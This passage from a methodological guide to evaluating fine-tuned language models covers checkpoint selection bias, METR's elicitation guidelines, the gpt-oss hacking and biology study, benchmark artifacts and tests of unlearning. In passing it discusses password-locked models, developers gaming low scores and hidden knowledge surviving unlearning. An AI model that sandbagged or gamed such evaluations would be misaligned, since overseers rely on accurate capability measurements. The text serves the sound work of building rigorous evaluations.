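The error formulas are also valid only if the evaluator didn't use test scores to decide which model to report. Fine-tuning involves many choices, such as the prompt wording, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the checkpoint to keep. If the evaluator makes these choices by comparing test scores, luck will inflate the reported score, even if the training data contained no test questions.

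Choosing on a separate validation set avoids this. Luck still inflates the winner's validation score, but its test score is as likely to be too low as too high.

### How much luck can twenty checkpoints add?

Suppose a training run produces 20 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 40%, and the evaluator scores them all on the same 150 test questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.4 × 0.6/150), or 4 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the checkpoints' errors were independent, the best one would score about 7.5 points too high, and the evaluator would report an accuracy of 47% or 48% instead of 40%.

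Checkpoints from one run tend to get the same questions right, so their errors are correlated and the best score is less inflated. If the correlation between any two checkpoints' errors is c, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − c). The table gives the excess in percentage points.

| Options compared | Independent errors | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
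| 100 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

Five prompts, four learning rates and five checkpoints already give 100 options. These options differ from one another more than neighbouring checkpoints do, so their errors are probably less correlated. A test with 600 questions would halve every number in the table, while a test made of large task families would raise them because its standard error is larger.

### What if the evaluator wants the maximum?

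Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities may argue that they should report the highest score, because an attacker who has the model's parameters can also train 20 checkpoints and keep the best. What Redwood Research calls "human-bounding elicitation" has to account for such an attacker. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, likewise tells evaluators with several versions of a model to use the highest-performing one.

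This is a good reason to look for the best checkpoint, but not to report the score used to select it. Suppose the checkpoints' true accuracies vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and measurement adds an independent error of 4 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5 points, and the best of 20 will score about 49% on average. Only 9/25 of the variance in observed scores comes from differences in true accuracy, so an attacker who chose the same checkpoint would get about 43% on further tasks of this kind. The other 6 points came from luck on these 150 questions.

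An attacker who can tell whether a break-in has worked may try many times and need only one success. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore reports how often at least one of 12 attempts at a hacking challenge succeeds. This measure also takes the best of several results, but an attacker can obtain that result in practice, and estimating it doesn't require choosing among models by their test scores.

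To find out how much of a high score is real, the evaluator can choose a checkpoint by any method, then test it once on fresh questions that played no part in the choice. With 150 fresh questions, the standard error would again be about 4 points, too large to distinguish 43% from 49% reliably. With 1,000 independent questions, it would be 1.6 points. If the evaluator dislikes the result and picks another checkpoint, the fresh questions have become a second validation set.

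An outside body can keep fresh items away from developers. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme that tests volunteered models on blind data in a sequestered environment to reduce the risk of contamination. This makes it hard to train on the questions, but a developer who could submit 20 versions and see every score could still pick one that scored highest by chance, so submissions would also need a limit.

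### METR's development and test suites

METR's 2024 guidelines are an early written procedure for keeping tuning separate from testing. The evaluator improves the model's fine-tuning, prompts and tools on a development suite, then runs the result on a separate test suite. A footnote suggests a further set of training tasks, so that the evaluator doesn't fine-tune on the development tasks. The companion protocol recommends starting with METR's public tasks for development and its non-public tasks for testing.

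The guidelines sort failures into three kinds, which the evaluator handles differently in the two suites.

| Kind of failure | Example | In development | In the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, patch the run, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it by training or better tools | Leave it as a failure |
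| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it exhausts its budget | Fix it, or decide to patch it in both suites | Leave it, unless the evaluator decided to patch it |

The evaluator can end development after dealing with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, the evaluator can stop after dealing with the five largest causes of failure.

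Fixing a failure in the final test lets information from the test influence the score. METR accepts this for spurious failures because the fixes should work on nearly any set of tasks. METR's guidelines are stricter about fixes for a single task. If a browsing tool can't display a web page that one task requires, METR treats this as underperformance, even though it looks like a bug, because adding special code for that page could overfit the agent to the task.

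The permitted repairs can lead to different scores. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 test tasks, fails 40 for real reasons and refuses 20. Counting the refusals as successes gives 60%. If the evaluator stops the model from refusing and reruns those 20 tasks, it might solve half of them, as it did with the others, for a score of 50%. Rerunning gives a better estimate of ability, because counting refusals as successes gives only an upper limit.

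Other parts of the guidelines also favour high scores. If excluding or repeating runs lowers the total substantially, METR considers it evidence of gaming. It also wants specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotations of a known solution, before an evaluator drops a task on which the model did well. These rules make sense when a developer has an interest in a low score. A hospital deciding whether a model is good enough to use would need stricter rules about which successes to count.

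If a model scores much higher on the development suite than on the test suite, the evaluator may have overfitted it to the development tasks. METR recommends that the evaluator then also test an agent less closely fitted to those tasks, to see whether overfitting is lowering the test score. But the test tasks may also be harder, or the model may have seen solutions to the public development tasks in pretraining. The evaluator should therefore score both suites before elicitation as well, since overfitting during elicitation can't explain a gap that already existed.

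A developer who wants a low score can also benefit from luck. Suppose a safety argument requires 95% confidence that a model is below some threshold, and the first interval includes the threshold. The companion protocol allows the developer to rerun all the tasks until the interval falls below the threshold, but it requires a correction for early stopping, because each extra look at the results is another chance for an unusually low score to end the test. A simple but strict correction for up to five looks is to use a 99% interval each time, which keeps the total chance of error to at most 5%.

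Outsiders can check much of this procedure. A reviewer can read the transcripts of the failed test runs and judge whether the evaluator classified each failure correctly. The guidelines also suggest trying the whole process on a password-locked model, like those of Greenblatt and colleagues, to see whether the lock affects the final score.

METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses. When it wrote them, it hadn't carried out a full evaluation using this method or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave differently. It doesn't appear to have revised the guidelines since. In August 2026 they still contained a promise to add a reference figure after a full trial run.

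### How the gpt-oss study divided its hacking challenges

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on the 264 easier and uncategorised hacking challenges, used Cybench to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional challenges for the final test.

OpenAI used Cybench to decide when to stop training, so scores on the professional challenges did not affect that decision. It also left the trained model out of its chart of results on the collegiate challenges, because the model had been trained on them.

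The main weakness of this split is that it holds out challenges by difficulty rather than by source. The challenges came from public competitions, including CSAW, SEKAI and GoogleCTF, and an expert at OpenAI sorted them by the skill they require. A single competition could have supplied both an easy challenge for training and a professional one for the test. If its organisers reused software or a trick, training on the easy challenge would help with the hard one. Wallace and colleagues don't report whether any competition contributed to both sets.

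They also don't explain how they found the overlapping Cybench challenges they removed. Comparing names would find a challenge that appears in two collections, but it would miss two challenges with different names that depend on the same programming mistake.

The model could also browse the web, so it might have found a solution during an attempt. To prevent this, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 list every web domain with a solution or source code for each challenge, repeated the search a few times, and blocked those domains. They also blocked any page that contained the hidden string or the challenge's name, except for a few names that were ordinary security terms. They saw no cheating with the browser. But blocking websites doesn't help if solutions were already in gpt-oss's pretraining data, which is a real possibility with public challenges.

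### Related sources in the biology data

For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained on a mix of public and internal datasets and tested on different ones. The public training data included biology questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The internal data included organic chemistry questions, web-browsing tasks and tasks that rewarded the model for not refusing.

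No dataset appears in both the training and test lists, but at least three groups of related material do.

| Shared source or subject | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench, a collection of tests for biology research | Cloning Scenarios | ProtocolQA |
| Gryphon Scientific, which helped OpenAI write biosecurity questions | A brainstorming dataset on tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and free-response questions |
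| Errors in laboratory protocols (written instructions for experiments) | BioLP-bench, and protocols from the internet into which o3 had put errors | ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench |

A shared source doesn't prove that anything leaked. Cloning Scenarios and ProtocolQA may have little in common beyond their authors' habits.

The Gryphon datasets are closer in subject, since the training data and the test both include material on tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down). OpenAI describes the multiple-choice test as uncontaminated because it wrote the questions with Gryphon and never published them. The model is therefore unlikely to have seen the questions on the web, but answers could still have leaked from the other Gryphon dataset, which the researchers used for training. The same specialists could have put the same piece of know-how into both.

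The third group seems the most likely to leak. In ProtocolQA, a model reads a commonly published protocol with an error added, along with a description of the failed result, and must suggest a correction. The synthetic training data also consisted of published protocols with errors. Suppose both include the same DNA extraction procedure, but the training version omits a washing step and the test version gives the wrong temperature. A model that remembers the rest of the training version could notice the wrong temperature without working out why the experiment failed. This would resemble the leak that Ding and colleagues called time travel, in which a model has already seen the repaired version of a flawed program.

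OpenAI blocked the model's access to protocols.io, a website of laboratory protocols, while it was answering ProtocolQA. Wallace and colleagues don't report whether they also kept ProtocolQA's protocols out of the synthetic training data, and they don't report any search for overlap between the biology training and test sets.

They don't mention a validation set for biology either, or say how they chose the final checkpoint. They do plot scores on Gryphon's free-response questions during training. These scores didn't bias the results if they kept the last checkpoint, but if they kept the one with the best test scores, the results include some of the luck calculated above.

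### How reviewers changed the training data

METR (2025) reviewed the gpt-oss study before the model's release, under an agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published review. Its recommendations show how hard it can be to elicit an ability strongly while keeping training and test sets apart. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR therefore considered ProtocolQA especially important for deciding whether a model had reached the High level, and recommended fine-tuning on data more like it. OpenAI responded by adding the protocols with errors from o3 to the training data.

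Wallace and colleagues give a similar reason for adding this data. In their initial experiments, models were furthest behind experts at debugging protocols. Test results therefore influenced the training data, which made ProtocolQA partly a development task. This is reasonable for estimating what an attacker could achieve, since an attacker would also work on the model's weaknesses, but it makes ProtocolQA less suitable as the final test.

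TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added to the study after reviewers asked for further checks, was a better candidate for a final test. Scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols that they had used in the laboratory and that can't be found online. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps significantly. These requirements make it much less likely that a test protocol was also in the training data.

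TroubleshootingBench has three questions on each of 52 protocols, but the comparison between models and experts uses only one question per protocol to avoid treating related questions as independent. That leaves 52 questions, so scores between 30% and 50% have a standard error of six or seven percentage points. The training data also included tasks on finding errors in protocols, so a high score would be evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar protocols, but not unfamiliar kinds of laboratory work.

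The missing overlap checks do little to weaken OpenAI's conclusion that the fine-tuned model stayed below High, because leakage and checkpoints that scored well by chance would mostly have raised its scores. The missing checks would matter more if someone used those scores to measure the model's knowledge of biology.

METR was also concerned about how OpenAI would interpret the scores. OpenAI told METR that it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology, but didn't share them or describe how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore can't check which scores would have counted as High.

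### What a report should state

More recent guidance asks evaluators to keep better records. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that overfitting during elicitation can lead evaluators to overestimate a model. It tells evaluators who refine a test over several rounds to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The British AI Security Institute has its researchers share negative results as well as positive ones, mainly to avoid duplicating work. Both practices would also let readers count the options an evaluator tried, which is necessary for judging how much of the best score may be due to luck.

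For a fine-tuning experiment, a report should state:

- what claim the score supports, and the rule that divided the tasks
- how many items and families each set contains, where they came from, and which sources supplied more than one set
- how the evaluator searched for overlap, and what they removed
- how many prompts, settings and checkpoints they compared, and on which items
- how many times they ran the final test, which failures they repaired, and the score with and without the repairs
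- the scores on the validation and test sets before and after fine-tuning, with intervals that allow for task families
- which score and threshold would decide the outcome, and when the evaluator fixed them

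## How can one tell that a model has learned the quirks of a benchmark?

A report could include everything on this list and still describe a gain that comes partly from artifacts, which are quirks of a benchmark that give away right answers. A search for leaked items won't find artifacts, because they run through the whole benchmark rather than linking one training item to one test item. To detect them, the evaluator has to alter the test and see how the trained model's score changes.

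Many artifacts are in the answer options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. One question asks which structures bacterial cells lack. The right option lists six structures, and every other option lists three. Another question asks for a change in entropy. Nine options end in the unit J/K, and the right one is 0, with no unit. A language model that worked through this question calculated 2.88 J/K and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K. It could have answered correctly without any thermodynamics by picking the option that looked different from the rest.

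Question writers also have recognisable habits. If a writer tends to put "always" or "never" in wrong options, a model trained on their questions can learn to avoid options containing those words.

Graders can introduce artifacts too. Suppose a grading program accepts any answer to a question about a failed experiment if the answer recommends repeating the control. A model trained with this grader could learn to put that advice in every answer. To check for this, the evaluator can pair each of the trained model's answers with the wrong question and grade them again. A sound grader should reject nearly all of them.

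### Why fine-tuning makes artifacts worse

The biology part of WMDP has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. Always choosing the longest option gives 46%, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found. A model that knows nothing about the subject and gives every option a probability of 0.25 has an average loss of −log 0.25, or 1.39. If it gives 0.46 to the longest option and 0.18 to each of the others, its average loss is

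−0.46 log 0.46 − 0.54 log 0.18 = 1.28

Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model toward the length rule because following the rule lowers the loss. Reinforcement learning does the same because choosing the longest option earns a reward 46% of the time.

The model can learn the length rule from few examples because the rule helps a little with almost every batch of questions, whereas a fact about one enzyme may help with only a single training question. The rule helps most on questions the model can't answer any other way, since the loss is already low when the model gives the right option a probability of 0.95. Artifacts are therefore a particular problem for tests at the edge of a model's ability, as tests for dangerous capabilities often are.

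Chandak and colleagues showed a small model, Qwen3-4B, only the options of MMLU-Pro questions and asked it to choose. It got 23% right, compared with 10% for guessing. After fine-tuning on options without questions, it got 41% right on held-out items.

### Hiding the question

In a partial-input test, the evaluator removes a part of each item that a solver should need, fine-tunes a model on the rest, and scores it on held-out items. If the model beats chance, the remaining part contains clues to the answer.

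The method became well known in 2018, when Poliak et al. and Gururangan et al. applied it to natural language inference. They gave their models only the second sentence of each pair, and the models still often beat simple guessing. In 2019, Geva et al. found that models could also learn the habits of individual annotators, and recommended that different people write the training and test items.

Chandak and colleagues ran the test on several current benchmarks. They trained on a benchmark's own training set if it had one. Otherwise they randomly split the test items in half, trained on one half and scored the other. The last column uses the same calculation as for the MuSR mysteries to estimate the share of items the model could answer from the options, assuming it guessed the rest.

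| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Accuracy from options alone (%) | Answered without guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| GoldenSwag (everyday situations) | 25 | 93 | 91 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 | 46 |

Options written by language models seem to make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options for MMLU's questions, and the share of items that the model could answer from options alone rose from about 19% to 34%. Qwen3-4B scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote every question and option.

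Qwen3-4B may have seen some of these benchmarks in pretraining and memorized answers, which would raise its score even if the benchmarks had no artifacts. Memorization is unlikely to be the main explanation, at least for TruthfulQA v2 and MMLU, because DeBERTa, a much smaller and older model, did about as well on them. On the ten-option benchmarks, DeBERTa learned nothing from the options, while Qwen3-4B clearly did. A chance-level score without the question is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark has no artifacts, since a stronger model might find them.

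Removing the items that a prompted model can guess doesn't remove the cues that a fine-tuned model can learn. GoldenSwag is a subset of an older benchmark, HellaSwag, selected to reduce its flaws. Without the question, models that were only prompted did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. After fine-tuning, however, the score without the question was 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. An evaluator who plans to fine-tune should therefore fine-tune for the partial-input test as well.

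### Removing guessable questions from a biology test

O'Brien and colleagues removed guessable items from WMDP's biology questions to study what a model knows when its pretraining data contain little biology that could be misused. They gave three language models the options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. The highest score came from Llama 3.3, whose training data end before WMDP's release, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers. All three models answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. If they had guessed independently and at random, they would all have been right on only about 20.

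The researchers set these 405 questions aside and kept the other 868. They then tested three of their own models, one pretrained on ordinary text and two on text with biology documents filtered out.

| Pretraining data | All questions (%) | 405 guessable questions (%) | 868 other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

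Removing the guessable questions lowers the unfiltered model's score by nearly 10 points. But many of these questions must depend on biological knowledge as well as test-taking tricks. The strong filter lowered the score on the guessable questions by 24 points, compared with about 9 on the others, and filtering out biology shouldn't make a model much worse at noticing the longest option. One guessable question asks what a certain viral enzyme does, and only one of the four options describes the enzyme correctly, so a reader who knows the enzyme can find the answer without seeing the question.

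In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to contain false information, then trained filtered models on the result. This often raised the models' scores on the multiple-choice biology test, even though the papers were meant to teach them the opposite of what it measures. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit cues in the questions. Some true facts may also have survived the rewriting.

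### Does success without the question mean that a model relies on shortcuts?

A model may also answer correctly without seeing the question by inferring it from the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the options from three benchmarks. All of the models beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC's school science questions, most of which have four options. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, one model reasoned that the question probably asked for a renewable resource and chose trees.

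Balepur and colleagues read 180 pieces of written reasoning for ARC, half from right answers and half from wrong ones. When the reasoning included a guess at the missing question, the guess matched the real question for 83% of the right answers and 9% of the wrong ones. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. The researchers argue that success without the question isn't always a flaw, because inferring a science question from four possible answers takes some knowledge of science.

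They also found shallow shortcuts. One question was about demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. One model chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer.

Written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose its answer, and the models may have remembered some questions from pretraining. However, the reasoning did pass several checks. In one, another model could predict the chosen answer from the reasoning more than 90% of the time. The reasoning is therefore useful evidence about individual items, but not proof.

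*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to test for flawed items. The toolkit reports a shortcut only if models find the right answer from the options alone and guess the question wrong. GPT-5, acting as the judge, agreed with human labels on 82% of items. The method requires a model to write down its guess at the question, so it doesn't work on a model fine-tuned to output only a letter.

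### Do models use the shortcuts when they can see the question?

A benchmark may contain artifacts that a model doesn't use when given the whole item. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with contrast pairs, which are two questions with the same options but different right answers. They searched 7,611 commonsense questions for pairs in which each question's right answer was also a wrong option for the other, then gave both questions those two answers as their only options. For example, both questions might have the options "the sun" and "the rain", with the sun right for one and the rain for the other.

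A model that uses only the options cannot distinguish the two questions, so it can do no better than 50% on such pairs. If some of the 12 models tested had owed their rank to shortcuts, they would have dropped in the ranking on these 820 questions, but none dropped far. The rankings on the original questions and the contrast pairs agreed on about 95% of model pairs (Kendall's τ was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten).

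This is good evidence that those models didn't rank highly because of shortcuts, but it is much less reassuring about a fine-tuned model. The researchers only prompted their models and didn't train them on thousands of items in which the same cues predicted the answer. Like equal preparation, a stable ranking doesn't show that the absolute scores are right.

There is little direct evidence on fine-tuned models. Balepur and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, and after either one it beat chance when shown only the answer options. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy more on the full questions than on the options alone. This suggests that the extra gain from reinforcement learning didn't come mainly from cues in the options, at least in this small model.

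An evaluator can still check a fine-tuned model for shortcuts by hiding the questions and showing only the answer options. If the model scores 62% on the full 200-question chemistry test, which has four options per question, and 45% with the questions hidden, then it gets at least 34 questions (17% of 200) right only when it can read them. The other 90 correct answers could reflect shortcuts, knowledge of chemistry or guesses. The 17-point difference therefore doesn't measure the model's true ability, since the model may know the answer to a question that also has a giveaway option.

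Evaluators can use contrast pairs to help decide between these explanations by counting the pairs in which the model gets both questions right. A model that chooses from the options alone gives the same answer twice, so it never gets both right. One that guesses at random gets both right in 25% of pairs, and one that knows the chemistry should do much better. If training raises the score on the original test but not the share of pairs with two right answers, the model has probably learned option cues.

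The main difficulty is finding enough pairs. Balepur and Rudinger could use only about 11% of their questions. At that rate, only about 20 of the 200 chemistry questions would be usable, and the evaluator would have to write more by hand.

### Reordering the options and changing the format

Reordering the answer options is the easiest test. A model can learn to favour option C if C is usually right in the training set, or memorise that C is the answer to a particular leaked question. If the evaluator moves every right answer to a new letter, a model that memorised the letters would get those questions wrong nearly every time, scoring below chance. Some models are sensitive to the order of options even without fine-tuning, so the evaluator should compare the drop in score with the drop for the same model before fine-tuning. Reordering can't reveal whether a model has learned to pick the longest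 option or the odd one out, because moving an option doesn't change its length or how it differs from the others.

Removing the answer options removes all the cues in them. The evaluator can turn the items into cloze questions, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, or have the tested model write its own answer and a second model judge whether it means the same as the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues call the second method answer matching and tested it on MATH, where a program can check written answers reliably. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, a small matching model agreed with the program at 0.97. Scores on a multiple-choice version of the same questions agreed with the program at only 0.26, mostly because the tested model picked the right option for problems it couldn't solve without the options.

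Some questions don't make sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues could use 126 of the 198 questions in GPQA's hardest set. In MMLU-Pro, they kept 493 of the 800 questions they examined by hand, and the set they kept had fewer questions on law, history and psychology. The evaluator should therefore compare scores with and without options on the same questions.

A model's score can also drop after a format change even if it hasn't learned the benchmark's quirks. Fine-tuning a model to output one letter may make it worse at writing full answers, even if its knowledge is intact. A few training examples in the new format, drawn from another subject, could restore this skill without teaching the tested material.

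A low score may instead reflect unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training two of their models on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training set, after filtering out the biology of concern. Scores on the 868 questions that were harder to guess rose by only about two points. The models had already seen many multiple-choice questions in pretraining, so they had little left to learn about the format.

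### Rewriting, regenerating and replacing the items

An evaluator can find out how far a gain extends by testing the model on paraphrases of the test items, then on new items made in the same way, and finally on a control benchmark. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) combines all three comparisons in a statistical method. It counts a model as contaminated if the model does better on the original benchmark than its score on another set of items would predict, whatever the cause.

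The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the method needs a group of other models for reference. Suppose a model scores 60% on the new items and 72% on the original benchmark, while reference models that score 60% on the new items typically score 37% on the original. The difference of 35 points is unexplained. The method then resamples the reference models and the items many times to test whether the gap could be due to chance.

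Dekoninck and colleagues tested this on models they had deliberately fine-tuned on half of a benchmark. Comparing original items with newly generated ones identified 60 of 61 such models. Comparing original items with paraphrases identified 41 of the 46 models trained on the original wording. The models it missed on GSM8K had trained for a single epoch. The method's estimates of score inflation also closely matched the gap between each model's scores on the half it had trained on and the other half.

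That last check can detect leaked items but not whether a model has learned the quirks of a whole benchmark. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, training raised the scores on both halves almost equally, so this gap was close to zero. Testing on new items from the same generator would not have revealed the problem either.

Who writes the new items therefore matters. Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate theirs, so the new items could lack the original writers' habits and have GPT-4 Turbo's. The evaluator can instead ask the original writers for 100 new questions and other people for another 100, giving both groups the same instructions. If the gain from training carries over only to the original writers' questions, the model has probably learned their style. The evaluator should test the model on both sets before and after training, since one set may be harder.

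A control benchmark can mislead when its format differs from that of the benchmark being checked. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than its MathQA score predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the difference in format caused most of this gap, because the model could reason in writing on GSM8K but had to choose an option immediately on MathQA. Such a result shouldn't count as a within-benchmark gain until the evaluator has tested the model on both benchmarks in the same format.

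### Comparing the gain on near and distant items

If the gain depends on similarity to particular training items, it should be larger for test items that closely match one. The evaluator can group the test items by similarity to their nearest training item, using the scores from the search for leaks, and compute the gain for each group. These made-up figures are for the chemistry test.

| Similarity to the nearest training item | Questions | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
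|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 50 | 32 | 76 | 44 |
| Second | 50 | 30 | 64 | 34 |
| Third | 50 | 30 | 58 | 28 |
| Lowest | 50 | 28 | 50 | 22 |

The decline suggests that some of the gain depends on close matches, but it doesn't prove a leak, because practising questions about acids should help most with other questions about acids. The groups are also small, so each gain has a standard error of nearly 8 points, assuming the same pattern of changed answers as in the earlier paired calculation. The 22-point difference between the top and bottom groups is only about twice its own standard error.

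A flat pattern proves even less. If the right answer is the longest option throughout the benchmark, choosing the longest option helps equally with near and distant items. The 22 points in the lowest group could come entirely from such a rule.

### Statistical contamination detectors

Other methods look for signs of memorisation in the model's probabilities. A simple detector measures the probability the model assigns to each test item's text. If some items get unusually high probabilities compared with similar items that the model can't have seen, the model may have trained on them. This could help detect test items in training data that a developer hasn't disclosed.

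The evidence on these detectors is discouraging so far. *ConStat* compared five of them with its own method, and four of the five needed items known to be clean to set a threshold. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tested ten detectors and found that some worked reasonably well after supervised fine-tuning on test items. All of them became weaker after later reinforcement learning, although much of the score inflation remained. Most detectors did little better than chance on models that had already learned to reason at length before the fine-tuning.

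In that last case, the models had also become more confident on unseen items similar to the training items, so there was little difference between the two for the detectors to find. This resembles what happened to the scores on MuSR. A detector that looks for memorised items will miss a model that has learned what all the items have in common, so a negative result is almost no evidence about whether the model has learned the benchmark's artifacts.

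### From results to a diagnosis

Each row assumes that the score on the original test rose after fine-tuning and that the evaluator also ran the changed test before and after training.

| What happens to the gain | Likeliest explanation | Another possibility to check |
|---|---|---|
| It disappears when right answers move to new letters | Memorised letters or a favourite position | The model was already sensitive to order |
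| It also appears with the question hidden, but not on contrast pairs | Cues in the options | The contrast pairs are too few or too hard |
| It appears both with the question hidden and on contrast pairs | Better knowledge, which also helps in inferring the question | Some items still contain cues |
| It disappears when the options are removed | Option cues or familiarity with the format | Training made the model worse at writing answers |
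| It disappears on paraphrases | Memorised wording | The paraphrases changed the meaning |
| It survives paraphrasing but not new items by the same writers | Leaked answers to particular items | The new items are harder |
| It survives new items by the same writers but not by others | The writers' habits, or a method that suits only their questions | The other writers covered different material |
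| It survives every change | Ability, whether brought out or taught | All the tests share an artifact |

Real results will often fall between these rows. If the gain is 32 points on the original chemistry test and 12 on new questions by other writers, about 20 points depend on something specific to the original test. The evaluator should report both gains, with an interval for the difference between them.

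Running many of these tests also makes a false diagnosis more likely. With seven independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. An evaluator with a limited budget should choose one or two tests in advance. For a multiple-choice benchmark, new questions by other writers, asked without options, are probably the best choice because they remove the most artifacts at once. The other tests are mostly unnecessary if the gain holds up on these questions, but they can help find out why if it doesn't.

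## How can ability that was brought out be told from ability that was taught?

Suppose the chemistry score rises from 30% to 62%, and the gain holds up on new questions by other writers. The model can now do more chemistry than it showed before, but it may have learned that chemistry from the training questions. A clean split stops the model from copying answers but doesn't rule this out, because a training set with no leaked items can still teach the method that the test items require.

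One way to tell them apart is to train on items that can help with the test items only if the model already has the answers to both. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses this design to study unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something, such as facts useful for building weapons. If a model answers badly after unlearning, it may have lost the facts or merely stopped giving them.

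### Facts that can't be guessed from one another

Deeb and Roger randomly split the supposedly forgotten facts into a set T for retraining and a set V for testing. The facts have to be independent, meaning that someone who knew all but one of them and the rest of the training data couldn't realistically guess the last one. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If retraining on T restores the answers in V, those answers must still have been in the model's parameters.

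Let Y be the answer to one question, θ the parameters before unlearning and U(θ) the parameters after it. Unlearning has fully removed the fact only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In their example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, the parameters after complete unlearning should not be predictably different. The definition only works for answers that general knowledge doesn't give away, since anyone can rule out that the organisation is a million years old.

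They used four datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Why one fact shouldn't reveal another |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | The events are mostly unconnected |
| MMLU | Exam questions in ten groups of subjects | Training and test questions come from different groups |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions on biology and cybersecurity | A filter removed similar questions and questions that test a skill |
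| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their years of birth | A program chose the years at random |

Some WMDP questions came from one template, such as asking which arguments make a piece of code return a given value, and others asked for the same fact. Deeb and Roger removed these with keywords and an embedding search at low similarity thresholds, which cut 3,260 questions to 785. They say most of the removed questions were false positives. They divided the remaining questions into five parts of 157, retrained on four parts (628 questions) and tested on the fifth. The other datasets had the same sizes.

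Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. One method raises the model's loss on the facts, another disrupts its internal activations on harmful prompts, and the third trains it on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger then measured

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

Both models get the same retraining, so practising the question format should help both. For the three datasets of facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method when unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

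Because the questions have four options, guessing alone gives a recovery rate well above zero. If the original model scores 80%, a model that only guesses scores 25%, which is a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%. At a recovery rate of 88%, the unlearned model would score about 70%. Counting only points above chance, it would still have recovered 45 of 55, or 82%.

### A model that never knew the answers

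To check whether retraining on T had taught something useful for V, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining on birthdays to a model that had never learned any of them. Its highest accuracy was 31.2%.

This score is six points above chance, but luck could explain the difference. They reported the best of 36 results, from six learning rates with six epochs each. If a model only guessed, the best of 36 results on tests of this size would be about 30% to 32%. The control run therefore gives no evidence that learning some birthdays helps a model guess others.

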